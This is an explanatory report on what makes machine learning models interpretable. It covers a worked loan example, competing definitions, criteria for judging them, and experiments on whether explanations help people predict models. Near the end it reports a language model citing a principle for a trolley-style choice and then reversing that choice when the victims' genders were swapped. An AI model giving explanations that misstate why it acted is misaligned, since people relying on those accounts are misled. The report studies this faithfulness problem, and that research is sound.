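# What makes a machine learning model interpretable: definitions and the criteria they must satisfy

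## What does it mean to say that a machine learning model is hard to understand?

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. The result is a model, which takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as approve or reject. Some models are short enough to read in a minute. Others contain billions of numbers, and an engineer who can look at every one of them may still be unable to say why the model rejected a particular applicant. Researchers call the readable models interpretable and the rest opaque. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as how far people can understand what goes on inside a model, including the reasons for a particular output.

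That works as a first definition, but it doesn't specify which people it means, how much they need to understand, or whether they need to understand the model's behaviour or the way someone has written the model down. The last question is easier to see with a model small enough to check by hand.

### One loan rule, written three ways

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has a high income and whether they have missed a payment, using 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lender's model approves applicants who have a high income and no missed payment, and rejects everyone else. Lending is a natural example because US credit regulation requires creditors to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, as Broniatowski (2021) points out in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

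Mathematically, a model is a function, a rule that gives one output for each input. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f<sub>θ</sub>(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers in the rule that are estimated from data. Newton's law of gravity is a model with one parameter, the gravitational constant. In their view, a machine-learned model differs from Newton's law mainly in size.

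The loan rule can be written as a decision tree, a sequence of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The first question is whether the applicant has a high income. If not, the decision is to reject. If so, the next question is whether the applicant has missed a payment. The decision is to reject if they have and to approve if they haven't.

A linear model does the same job by multiplying each input by a number called a weight, adding up the results and comparing the total with a cut-off. If high income has a weight of 1 and a missed payment has a weight of −1, the score is income − missed. The lender approves at a score of 1 or more.

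A neural network chains many such sums together. Its nodes are arranged in layers, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between nodes. In a common design, each node adds up its weighted inputs and replaces any negative total with zero before passing the result on. Without this step, the whole chain would be equivalent to a single sum. A network for the loan rule needs only one such node, h = max(0, income − missed), and approves if h exceeds 0.5.

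Here are all four possible applicants in each form:

| High income | Missed payment | Tree | Score | Network (h) | Decision in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no high income: stop | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | no high income: stop | −1 | 0 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | high income, nothing missed | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | high income, payment missed | 0 | 0 | reject |

The three forms give the same decision for all four combinations of the two yes/no inputs, so they compute the same function. The bend in the network changes a value only in the second row, where it turns −1 into 0, and the network rejects the applicant either way.

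### Where the numbers come from

A person picked the weights above, but in practice training sets them by optimisation, which automatically adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on a set of examples.

The linear form is small enough to follow this through. Suppose the lender has one past applicant of each kind and marks the right answer as 1 for approve and 0 for reject. The score is now a × income + b × missed, with a and b unknown. The error is the squared gap between the score and the right answer, summed over the four applicants. If a and b are both 0, every score is 0 and the error is 1, which comes entirely from the one applicant who should have got the loan.

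Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly makes the small change to the parameters that lowers the error fastest. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves a to 0.2 and leaves b unchanged, and the error falls to 0.68. The second step gives a = 0.32 and b = −0.04, with an error of 0.54. The parameters settle at a = 2/3 and b = −1/3, where no small change lowers the error further. The scores for the rows of the table, in order, are then 0, −1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so a cut-off of 0.5 approves only the right applicant.

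Training produced the number two-thirds; nobody chose it. The trained score makes the same decisions as the hand-written one but uses different numbers, and a different error measure or set of examples could have produced others. Training a tree works similarly, except that it mostly determines which question goes where. Large networks get their weights by the same kind of repeated adjustment, from billions or trillions of examples. Optimisation also produces features that no programmer specified. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe image models in which the early layers detect edges and simple shapes and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

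### Function or form?

The tree, the score and the network compute the same function, so they are equally interpretable unless interpretability depends on the form in which the function is written. If it does, they may differ, and someone could make an opaque model interpretable by rewriting it, without changing any of its decisions.

Suppose we add a second node to the loan network, max(0, missed − income − 1), whose value counts against the applicant with a weight of 7.3. The node's value is 0 for all four applicants, so the network still computes the same function. But a reader now has to work out that the node has no effect, and with a few hundred nodes like it most readers would give up. The larger network therefore seems less interpretable than the original.

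Gambhir and colleagues argue that interpretability is primarily a feature of a function's form, meaning how it depends on its inputs and parameters, and that the particular parameter values hardly matter. Their example is Newton's law of gravitation, which would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1. They allow for exceptions, since setting a parameter to zero can simplify a model.

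Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, is harder to classify. He notes that researchers use "model" loosely for the training algorithm, the trained function, or a whole family of functions, such as all linear functions, and he reserves the word for the family. He rates the interpretability of the trained function, which he calls a predictor and defines as simply a mathematical function. But he also holds that a predictor is more transparent when it has few non-zero parameters, and the number of parameters depends on how the function is written. The padded loan network has more parameters than the plain one, though the two are the same mathematical function.

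From here on, "model" means the trained function together with the form it is written in. The tree, the score and the network are therefore three models that compute the same function, and whether they differ in interpretability depends on the definition used.

Nobody would call any form of the loan example opaque, because a reader can always fall back on the four-row table. With thirty yes/no inputs there are more than a billion kinds of applicant, too many for a table, so any understanding has to come from the model's form or a summary of it. For this reason, Gambhir and colleagues place deep networks (networks with many layers) near the bottom of their scale. A person can inspect the complete code of such a network and still not follow it, much as one could in principle calculate the next output of a pseudo-random number generator but in practice cannot. Only proprietary models rank lower,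 because outsiders cannot inspect them at all. Gambhir and colleagues put simple trees and linear models towards the top, but warn that the ranking is subjective. Lipton (2016) had already questioned whether linear models deserve their reputation in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which separates several levels of transparency from explanations given after the fact.

### Interpretability and explainability

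Researchers also use the term "explainability", but they disagree on how it relates to interpretability. Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Interpretability*, uses the two interchangeably and keeps "explanation" for accounts of single predictions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, identifies two other positions. Some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, on the ground that a model's visible workings explain its outputs by default. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. Zhong instead defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct an account and communicate it to someone else. Under these definitions, people must also interpret explanations, and they may do so incorrectly.

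Leblanc instead uses interpretability to mean what a person can understand from the predictor alone, and explainability to refer to methods that present information hidden in the predictor. Rudin (2018) makes a similar distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, between inherently interpretable models and black boxes explained using a second model.

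Broniatowski, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on experimental psychology to distinguish explanation from interpretation. He uses "explanation" for a description of the mechanism that led to an output, and "interpretation" for the output's meaning in context, given the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. In another of his examples, an algorithm turns down a would-be tenant. The explanation is the equation's coefficients and the calculation showing that the applicant's values give a result below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because they have no rental history, from which the applicant can also work out what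 to do about it.

This idea draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people form a detailed representation of information and a simple "gist" at the same time, and prefer to base decisions on the least precise one that still makes a meaningful distinction. Broniatowski infers that different users need different outputs. A developer looking for a bug wants to know the mechanism, which may only confuse a user without technical training.

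Under the NIST distinction between explanation and interpretation, rewriting the loan model's function in a different form may change its explanation without changing its interpretation. For the applicant with a high income and a missed payment, the explanation depends on which form the lender uses. It could be a path through two questions, a score of 1 − 1 = 0 that falls short of the cut-off, or a node with value 0. In all three cases, the interpretation can be that the missed payment prevented approval.

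Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" and "explainability" in almost the opposite way from Broniatowski. They call understanding a model's workings interpretability, while he calls it explanation. They use explainability for the further step of connecting those workings to what scientists already know about the domain. That is closer to his interpretation, though he has the user's decision in mind and they have physics. Two readers who agree completely about a model could therefore contradict each other if one calls it interpretable but unexplained and the other calls it explained but uninterpretable.

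People who work with these systems don't agree either. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists in language technology from industry and academia. Seven thought "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable. Ten connected interpretability with a model's inner workings, and ten connected explainability with the reasons for an output, regardless of the inner workings. Fifteen people are too few to show how common each usage is, but the researchers' definitions varied more than the practitioners', so the confusion is unlikely to come from practitioners not knowing the literature.

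ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) also acknowledges a "terminological inconsistency" in the field. It uses explainability as the umbrella term and defines it as a property of an AI system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. Specifying the audience is useful because a system can be explainable to its engineers but not to its customers. The definition also covers the whole system, not just the model.

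Because these terms have no standard usage, this report defines them as follows. Interpretability is the umbrella term and means, roughly, how well people can understand a model, though researchers dispute how to make that precise. Opacity is the absence of interpretability, meaning that something prevents a person from understanding the model. Transparency is narrower than interpretability and means that people can inspect and understand the model's own workings. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces after training. It is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. The term "explainability" appears only where an author under discussion uses it.

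### Five families of definition

Definitions of interpretability differ in what they take as the deciding fact.

- **Human ability.** A model is interpretable if a person can do something with it, such as consistently predict its result, the test in one definition that Molnar quotes.
- **Mathematical property.** A model is interpretable if it has some feature that one can state formally, such as a small number of parameters or a short description.
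- **Cause of the difficulty.** A model is opaque because of whatever makes it hard to understand, for instance a mismatch between the way optimisation sets its parameters and the way people reason.
- **Available explanations.** A model is interpretable according to the explanations it admits, whether a person reads them off its own form or a separate method supplies them.
- **Purpose.** A model is interpretable if people can understand it well enough for a particular job, such as giving a rejected applicant a reason or finding a fault.

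## What must a good definition of interpretability do?

Researchers need a way to tell which of the five families of definition are good. Lipton reviewed the literature in 2016 and found that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims that used it were "quasi-scientific". The variety of motives and methods he found suggested that the term was ill-defined. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) complained that the proof of a model's interpretability was sometimes just an appealing picture.

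Simply Statistics' *When do we need interpretability?* (2017) quotes an abstract in which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim describe two common approaches to interpretability. Some researchers declare a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few non-zero weights, and then search for the best model in that class. Others assume that a system must be interpretable somehow if it is useful in an application, although a spam filter can be useful simply because it is accurate.

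### Why people want interpretable models

Lipton also asked what people wanted interpretability for, and found five motives in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fair decisions.

Trust has several meanings. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, sufficient accuracy already justifies it and interpretability adds nothing. It could also mean feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to give it control. When deciding whether to give a model control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong, as well as how many. If it makes mistakes only where people would make them too, giving it control should not make the expected results worse.

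The causal motive is the hope that a model will help people find causes, such as smoking as a cause of lung cancer. But training only rewards a model for finding associations, and an unobserved factor may cause them. Transferability concerns whether a model will still work when circumstances change. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The association was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

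A model is informative if it gives a decision-maker more than just an answer. A diagnostic model could show a doctor similar past cases without revealing anything about how it works. Fairness is also a motive for interpretability when a model predicts something like a defendant's risk of reoffending, because an accuracy score offers little assurance that the model doesn't discriminate by race.

In Lipton's view, people ask for interpretability when the usual measure of success, accuracy on test examples, leaves out something they care about. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to be ethical and legal as well as productive, but ethics is hard to turn into a number that a computer can maximise.

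These reasons for wanting interpretability don't define it. People can satisfy several of them without it. For example, a lender can look for discrimination by comparing approval rates across groups, without examining the model. A model can also be easy to read and fail to satisfy one of them. The loan score from the previous section, income − missed, is about as readable as a model can be, yet it provides no evidence that missed payments cause defaults. If "interpretable" meant "serves one of the five motives", the lender's comparison would make any model interpretable.

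### Krishnan's argument from imprecision

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretable" and related words such as "explicable" and "understandable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so more careful writing alone would not solve the problem. Suppose a researcher formally defines a model as interpretable if it has at most ten non-zero weights. To check this definition, we would have to compare it with an adequate account of what interpretability is. Krishnan thinks no such account exists, so nobody can assess whether the ten-weight rule captures the concept.

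Defining an interpretable model as an "understandable" one doesn't help, because it leaves open what understanding an algorithm involves. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists three things a person might need to understand: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. Krishnan stresses that the workings and the reasons can differ. Someone who explains their answer by describing their neurons firing hasn't given a reason for it. Similarly, the loan network's arithmetic can't justify a rejection by itself, because it would be the same even if missed payments had no bearing on whether people repay loans.

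Krishnan separately argues that people should pursue the ends of interpretability directly, but she doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) treats the confusion between terms as a reason to keep trying to define interpretability.

The history of computability suggests that we can judge a formal version of a concept without first having an adequate account of the concept, which her argument from imprecision assumes we need. Before 1936, mathematicians had an informal idea of a calculation that a person could carry out by following fixed rules, but no exact definition. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed one. Mathematicians came to accept the proposals because they gave the right answer for the calculations everyone already agreed about, and because the two definitions, though very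 different, turned out to cover the same functions. Concepts can also be useful while they remain imprecise. Scientists have explained a great deal since Carl Hempel's work on scientific explanation in 1948, even though philosophers have failed to agree on a theory of it in that time, as Räz (2024) points out in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*.

So imprecision alone doesn't make it pointless to look for a definition of interpretability. But the comparison with computability is only partly encouraging, because definitions of interpretability have not converged as those of computability did.

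### One notion or several?

Pluralists think the definitions needn't converge. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, reaches this view by studying models that people find easy to understand, rather than neural networks, which they don't. In a linear model, a given change in one input always has the same effect on the score. In the loan score, for instance, a missed payment subtracts 1 whoever the applicant is. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives each region its own answer, so you can't infer what happens in one region from what happens in another. In the loan tree, a missed payment matters only if the applicant has a high income. Räz concludes that people understand a linear model through its formula and a tree through the way it divides up the inputs.

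He also looked for a mathematical property that could define interpretability for both kinds of model. Linearity, smoothness and continuity all fail, because small trees generally lack them. Monotonicity, which means the output never reverses direction as an input rises, also fails. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give the same output for every input.

Räz accepts that interpretability is not a single thing, but disagrees with Lipton that it is ill-defined. He compares it to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but mathematicians have clear criteria for checking any given proof. Likewise, he argues, we can state clearly what a person understands about a particular decision tree or linear model. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, similarly suggest that understanding a model means being able to answer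 several types of question about it, and they accept that this may not produce a unified picture.

I find Räz's case against a single mathematical property convincing, but pluralism makes it easy to cheat.

If every paper can use its own definition of interpretability, any researcher can choose one that their own model meets. Räz hopes to prevent this with a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation and a limited set of acceptable answers to each, but he says nobody has identified these sets yet.

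Each definition needs testing on its merits. The seven criteria below are this report's own, drawn largely from researchers' complaints about existing definitions. They apply whether a definition is meant to cover all of interpretability or only one kind.

### 1. It sorts the clear cases correctly

A definition should classify a tree with a few questions and a linear model with a few inputs as interpretable, and a deep network with billions of weights as opaque. Without such clear cases, we couldn't tell a definition of interpretability from a definition of something else. These cases come from Räz, but the size of the models matters. Lipton points out that a deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs could be less transparent than a compact network. The loan network with one node, for example, is easy to read.

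"A model is interpretable if it is linear" is both too narrow and too broad a definition, since it excludes a small decision tree but includes a linear model with 100,000 inputs. "A model is interpretable if anyone can inspect its code and parameters" is also too broad, because it includes every deep network whose developer publishes the weights.

We should test a definition of interpretability only against cases that nobody seriously disputes. If people disagree about whether a decision tree with 200 questions is interpretable, the definition should help settle the question.

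### 2. It does more than swap synonyms

Gilpin and colleagues require that humans be able to understand a system's operations. Beisbart and Räz object that this doesn't help much until we know what understanding is. Two engineers who disagree about whether the padded loan network is interpretable will disagree just as much about whether it is understandable. Räz warns that replacing "interpretability" with "grasping" has the same problem.

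*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defines a model as interpretable for a stakeholder if that person can understand it to a sufficient degree. This definition would also fail on its own, but Fleisher adds an account of understanding that gives us something to check. It is enough for a person to accept an explanation and be able to use its information about what depends on what. For example, a loan officer who understands the model can tell us that removing a missed payment would change the decision for an applicant with a high income, but not for one with a low income. Fleisher leaves open how much understanding is sufficient.

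### 3. It specifies who must understand what

Fleisher uses Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity: trade secrecy, a lack of technical training, and complexity that even the developers can't understand. A definition that refers only to "humans", like Gilpin and colleagues', doesn't settle whether a secret formula is interpretable if only its engineers understand it.

A good definition must specify the object of understanding as well as the audience. Suppose the pneumonia model is linear, with a negative weight for asthma. An analyst can tell from the weight exactly how asthma affects the prediction, but not why patients with asthma died less often, because the inputs don't include their treatment. The analyst understands the model but not the part of the world it describes. Beisbart and Räz quote another definition, from Murdoch and colleagues, that requires relevant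 knowledge about relationships either in the data or learned by the model. It doesn't specify which of the two the analyst needs.

Räz suggests specifying both what we want to explain and what we may use to explain it. For example, we might want to explain a single output, the whole function or the training procedure. An applicant may only want to know why they were rejected, but the explanation may still need to draw on the model's inner workings.

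### 4. It separates interpretability from its causes and their other effects

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) treats interpretability as a latent property, one that nobody can adjust or measure directly. Designers can adjust factors that influence it, such as the number of inputs or the user interface. Experimenters can measure its effects, such as whether people can predict the model's outputs or find its errors.

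A definition can go wrong by mistaking a cause or an effect of interpretability for interpretability itself. "A model is interpretable if people follow its recommendations" confuses it with a possible effect, since people may follow a model because it has a good record or because their manager insists. "A model is interpretable if it has few parameters" confuses it with a cause. Two decision trees can have equally many parameters, but a reader learns much less from one that asks about an anonymous input labelled V17 than from one that asks about income. Causes also have effects unrelated to understanding. For example, billions of weights make a network expensive to run as well as hard to read.

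A definition can still mention size. *Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (2022) distinguishes measures that respond to a change in interpretability from measures that cause one. If a developer replaces a decision tree with a neural network, people may take longer to work out the model's predictions, so the time they take responds to the change. If the developer makes a tree deeper, the added depth changes how interpretable the tree is. A definition based on depth would have to justify treating depth as part of interpretability rather than as one of many influences on it.

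### 5. It allows degrees and comparisons

A yes-or-no definition of interpretability needs a limit on how large a decision tree can be and still count as interpretable. If the limit is 20 questions, adding one more makes the tree uninterpretable, although a reader would hardly notice the difference. Räz therefore prefers a graded notion, in which interpretability declines as the tree grows.

A good definition should distinguish degrees of interpretability. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes a definition that does not. Experts in an industry draw up a set of constraints, and a model counts as interpretable only if it satisfies all of them. A model that misses one constraint out of ten is therefore classed as uninterpretable, just like a model that misses all ten. Counting how many constraints each model satisfies would distinguish the two,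 but the experts would then have to decide how much each constraint matters.

Comparisons don't require a single scale. Räz identifies four things that affect how interpretable a model is: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the shape of each input's separate effect, and the way inputs interact. These can pull in different directions. A generalised additive model has the form

f(X) = α + f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) + … + f<sub>n</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>),

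where α is a constant and each input has its own curve. The curves can be complicated, but the inputs never interact, so a reader can plot and study each curve separately. Another method, multivariate adaptive regression splines, uses simpler pieces made from bent lines but may multiply them together, which makes the effect of one input depend on another. Neither kind of model is more interpretable in every respect. It is enough for a definition to rank two models when one is ahead on every count, and it may leave other pairs unranked.

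### 6. It can show a claim of interpretability to be false

A claim that a model is interpretable is informative only if some evidence could count against it. This is why an attractive picture is not enough to prove that a model is interpretable. Lipton cites a suggestion that an interpretable model is one that developers can readily present "with visual or textual artifacts". It is hard to think of a model that would fail this test, because someone can produce a chart or a paragraph about almost any model. Explanation methods can even produce plausible-looking results for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

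Declaring a whole class of models interpretable has the same defect. If linear models with few weights are interpretable by definition, they count as interpretable even if every user misreads them. By contrast, the claim that loan officers can use a tree to predict nine out of ten decisions could turn out to be false. The insurance definition also allows a test, because anyone can check whether a model satisfies the agreed constraints.

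### 7. It guides the building or choice of models

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, complain that existing definitions give no guidance on how to design interpretable models. Suppose we define a model as interpretable to the degree that its users, after a year, can correctly answer questions about its decisions. This definition allows comparisons, and a claim based on it could prove false. But it wouldn't help an engineer choose between two designs today. Even after a year, the engineer would know which model did better but not why. *Measuring algorithmic interpretability* finds the same limitation in user studies.

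This criterion is in tension with the demand to separate interpretability from its causes, because engineers can only change the causes. A definition can meet both demands if it identifies the property and comes with evidence about which design choices promote it.

Requiring a definition to guide design also tests its usefulness more than its correctness. A doctor can define a disease correctly without knowing how to cure it, and a definition of interpretability could likewise be correct and still leave engineers unsure what to build. Failing to guide design is therefore a less serious fault than classifying a decision tree with only three questions as opaque.

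## Is a model interpretable if a person can follow or predict it?

Several well-known definitions define interpretability by what a person can do with a model, such as understand why it made a decision, predict its output or work through its calculation. People can usually do all of these with a small model, so small models don't show how the definitions differ.

Suppose a second lender uses a linear model with 5,000 inputs describing the applicant's accounts, such as the number of late payments in the last three months, six months and year. Many of the inputs are correlated, meaning they tend to rise and fall together. The model is still just a weighted sum and a cut-off, and anyone at the lender can look up any of the weights.

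### Understanding the cause of a decision

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". An explanation is one way to reach that understanding, but a designer can also make the decisions themselves easier to understand.

In the small loan model, a missed payment clearly caused the rejection of the applicant with a high income. The definition doesn't settle which problem caused the rejection of the applicant with both a low income and a missed payment. The tree rejects this applicant at the first question, without checking for missed payments, so a reader of the tree would blame the low income. A reader of the score sees 0 − 1 = −1 and would probably blame the missed payment. Fixing either problem alone would only have raised the score to 0, which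 is still a rejection.

With 5,000 inputs, a rejection may result from hundreds of small contributions, and when inputs are correlated, each weight is a poor guide to how much its input matters. Suppose the first lender records missed payments in two identical columns, with weights b and c. The score now depends only on b + c, so any pair of weights that sums to −1/3 fits the training data equally well. If gradient descent starts with both weights at 0, it ends with both at −1/6. If it starts with b = 1 and c = 0, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and it ends with b = 1/3 and c = −2/3. Someone who looked only at b would then think that missing a payment improves an applicant's chances. Near-identical columns cause a similar problem, because small changes in the data can shift weight from one column to the other.

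In Lipton's example, a linear model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Räz agrees that weights are fragile in this way, but replies that the fragility concerns how the model relates to the world, and that a person can still understand the function they have been given. That reply works for the duplicated column, since a reader who knows about the copy can add the two weights. It is less convincing for 5,000 correlated inputs, because nobody can keep track of which weights to add.

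### Predicting the output

The definition that Molnar quotes comes from *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016). Under this definition, the more consistently a person can predict a model's result, the more interpretable the model is. Anyone who has seen the small loan model can predict its result every time.

Correlation among the inputs makes the large model's weights hard to understand, but it can make the model's decisions easier to predict. If most of the inputs reflect how reliably someone pays their debts, a loan officer can guess most decisions from the payment history alone, without knowing any of the weights.

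### Following the calculation

Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency, which concern the whole model, its parts and its training.

A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. The small loan model takes seconds. At ten seconds per input, the 5,000-input model would take almost 14 hours for each applicant. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that simulatability could refer to either the size of the model or the work needed for one output, which can be very different. A full decision tree with 20 levels of questions has more than a million endpoints, but reaching one output takes only 20 questions.

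*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter standard by requiring that the intended user be able to simulate the entire decision process in their head, and reason about it, for any input. One of its examples is a list of seven if-then rules that predicts whether a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, will have a stroke within a year. Other researchers derived the list from the records of 12,586 patients, and it is about as accurate as competing models. A user goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. The fifth rule gives a 16% risk to patients over 60 with an altered state of consciousness, but only if none of the first four applies. A nurse could use the list correctly for every patient and still wrongly believe that 16% is the risk for everyone over 60 with an altered state of consciousness.

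Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The small loan model meets this standard, since the weight of −1 is the penalty for a missed payment. In the large model, each weight gives the effect of changing one input while the others stay the same. But a new late payment raises the three-month, six-month and one-year counts at once, so no single weight describes its effect.

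Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Lipton says we can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but we can't guarantee in advance that the methods used for deep networks will work on a new problem. The proof applies to the original loan score but not to the version with a duplicated column, which has infinitely many solutions. Someone could understand exactly how training set the 5,000 weights and still not understand the resulting model. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

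### Why trees and linear models suit different abilities

Räz borrows tests of understanding from the philosophy of science. These include whether a person can work out what would happen if something were different, and whether they can anticipate a model's general behaviour without calculating.

People pass these tests in different ways for linear models and trees. With a linear model, they can apply what they learn from one applicant to all the others, but with a tree, they must know every region. The tree's questions help by giving each region a short description, which an arbitrary division of the inputs might not have.

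A small decision tree can remain readable even if 5,000 inputs are available, because the reader can ignore any input the tree doesn't use. The same is true of a linear model with few non-zero weights. But a tree that keeps growing can fit any finite set of data perfectly, so its designer has to limit its size to keep it readable, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

If a definition defines interpretability by what people can do with a model, the choice of task can decide which model looks more interpretable. A decision tree makes it easy to work out the decision for one applicant, since a person only has to follow a single path. But a linear model with few inputs makes it easier to tell how much one more late payment would change an applicant's score, because the change is the same for everyone.

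### Three kinds of test

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to people in terms they can understand. On its own, this definition only replaces "interpretable" with "understandable". The paper then proposes three kinds of test that could make it more precise.

Application-grounded tests use real people doing a real task. For example, researchers could give a loan model to loan officers and measure whether the officers catch more mistakes or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help. These tests measure what the lender cares about, but experts' time is expensive.

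Human-grounded tests use a simplified task, often with lay people. Participants might choose the better of two explanations or predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation). They might also say what would need to change for the model to give a different output, such as approving a rejected applicant.

Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. Researchers measure a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of non-zero weights. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these tests are most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the proxy is good.

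### Do clear models help people?

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four large human-grounded experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They asked lay people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. They randomly gave each participant a model with either two inputs or eight, and showed either its weights or only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments that, with one exception, got the same rounded price from both models, so that only the presentation differed. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

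People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its weights. They would have done better to follow it more closely, since the model was more accurate than they were.

Seeing all eight weights didn't help people predict the model. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw all eight predicted it worse than the other groups did, including the group that saw no weights.

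The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment was far too high.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of showing the weights, for three-bathroom apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | people stayed closer to the bad price |
| 2 | 750 | prices scaled down to typical US levels | people stayed closer to the bad price |
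| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimates before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | half the participants got a warning about the unusual layout | people stayed closer to the bad price without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The researchers suggest that the weights distracted people from the unusual layout. They also suspect that predicting the model well did some harm in the first two experiments. People who knew the weights predicted the inflated price themselves, which may have anchored their own estimate. People who couldn't see the weights wrongly assumed that the model's price would reflect the unusual layout, so they started from a lower figure. The effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the prediction step, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

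These results come from lay people using one kind of model for one task, and experts might do better. Still, the results show that people who can predict a model may not catch its mistakes.

### Predicting language models

Nobody can work through the calculations of a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, so researchers test whether a model's explanation of one answer helps someone predict its answer to a related question. They call this counterfactual simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim used "counterfactual simulation" for a different task, finding a change that would produce a desired output.

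In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Each participant saw the model's answer to a starting question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the follow-up question, but sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

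Most recent studies use other language models as the predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

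If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations gave gains of 11% to 37%. The same formula gives about 5% for the people in Hong and Roth's experiment, though the tasks were different.

The averages don't show that between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictor models got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to either let a car kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

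Longer outputs make prediction harder to define. Two summaries of a news story can both be good and share few words, so expecting anyone to predict the exact text would be unreasonable. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, ask instead whether the output falls within the range the observer expected. They concede that people can't list everything in that range, which makes the test hard to apply.

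### Prediction without understanding

A deep network that reads handwritten digits is easy to predict. Almost anyone who sees a clear 7 will correctly say that the network will answer 7, because they can read the digit themselves. If being predictable were enough to make a model interpretable, this network would be highly interpretable even to people who had never heard of neural networks.

One response is to count only how much seeing the model or its explanation improves people's predictions, as Mayne and colleagues do. The digit network then scores zero, as it should. But a simple model whose behaviour people would have guessed anyway also scores zero, and the loan rule may well be such a model.

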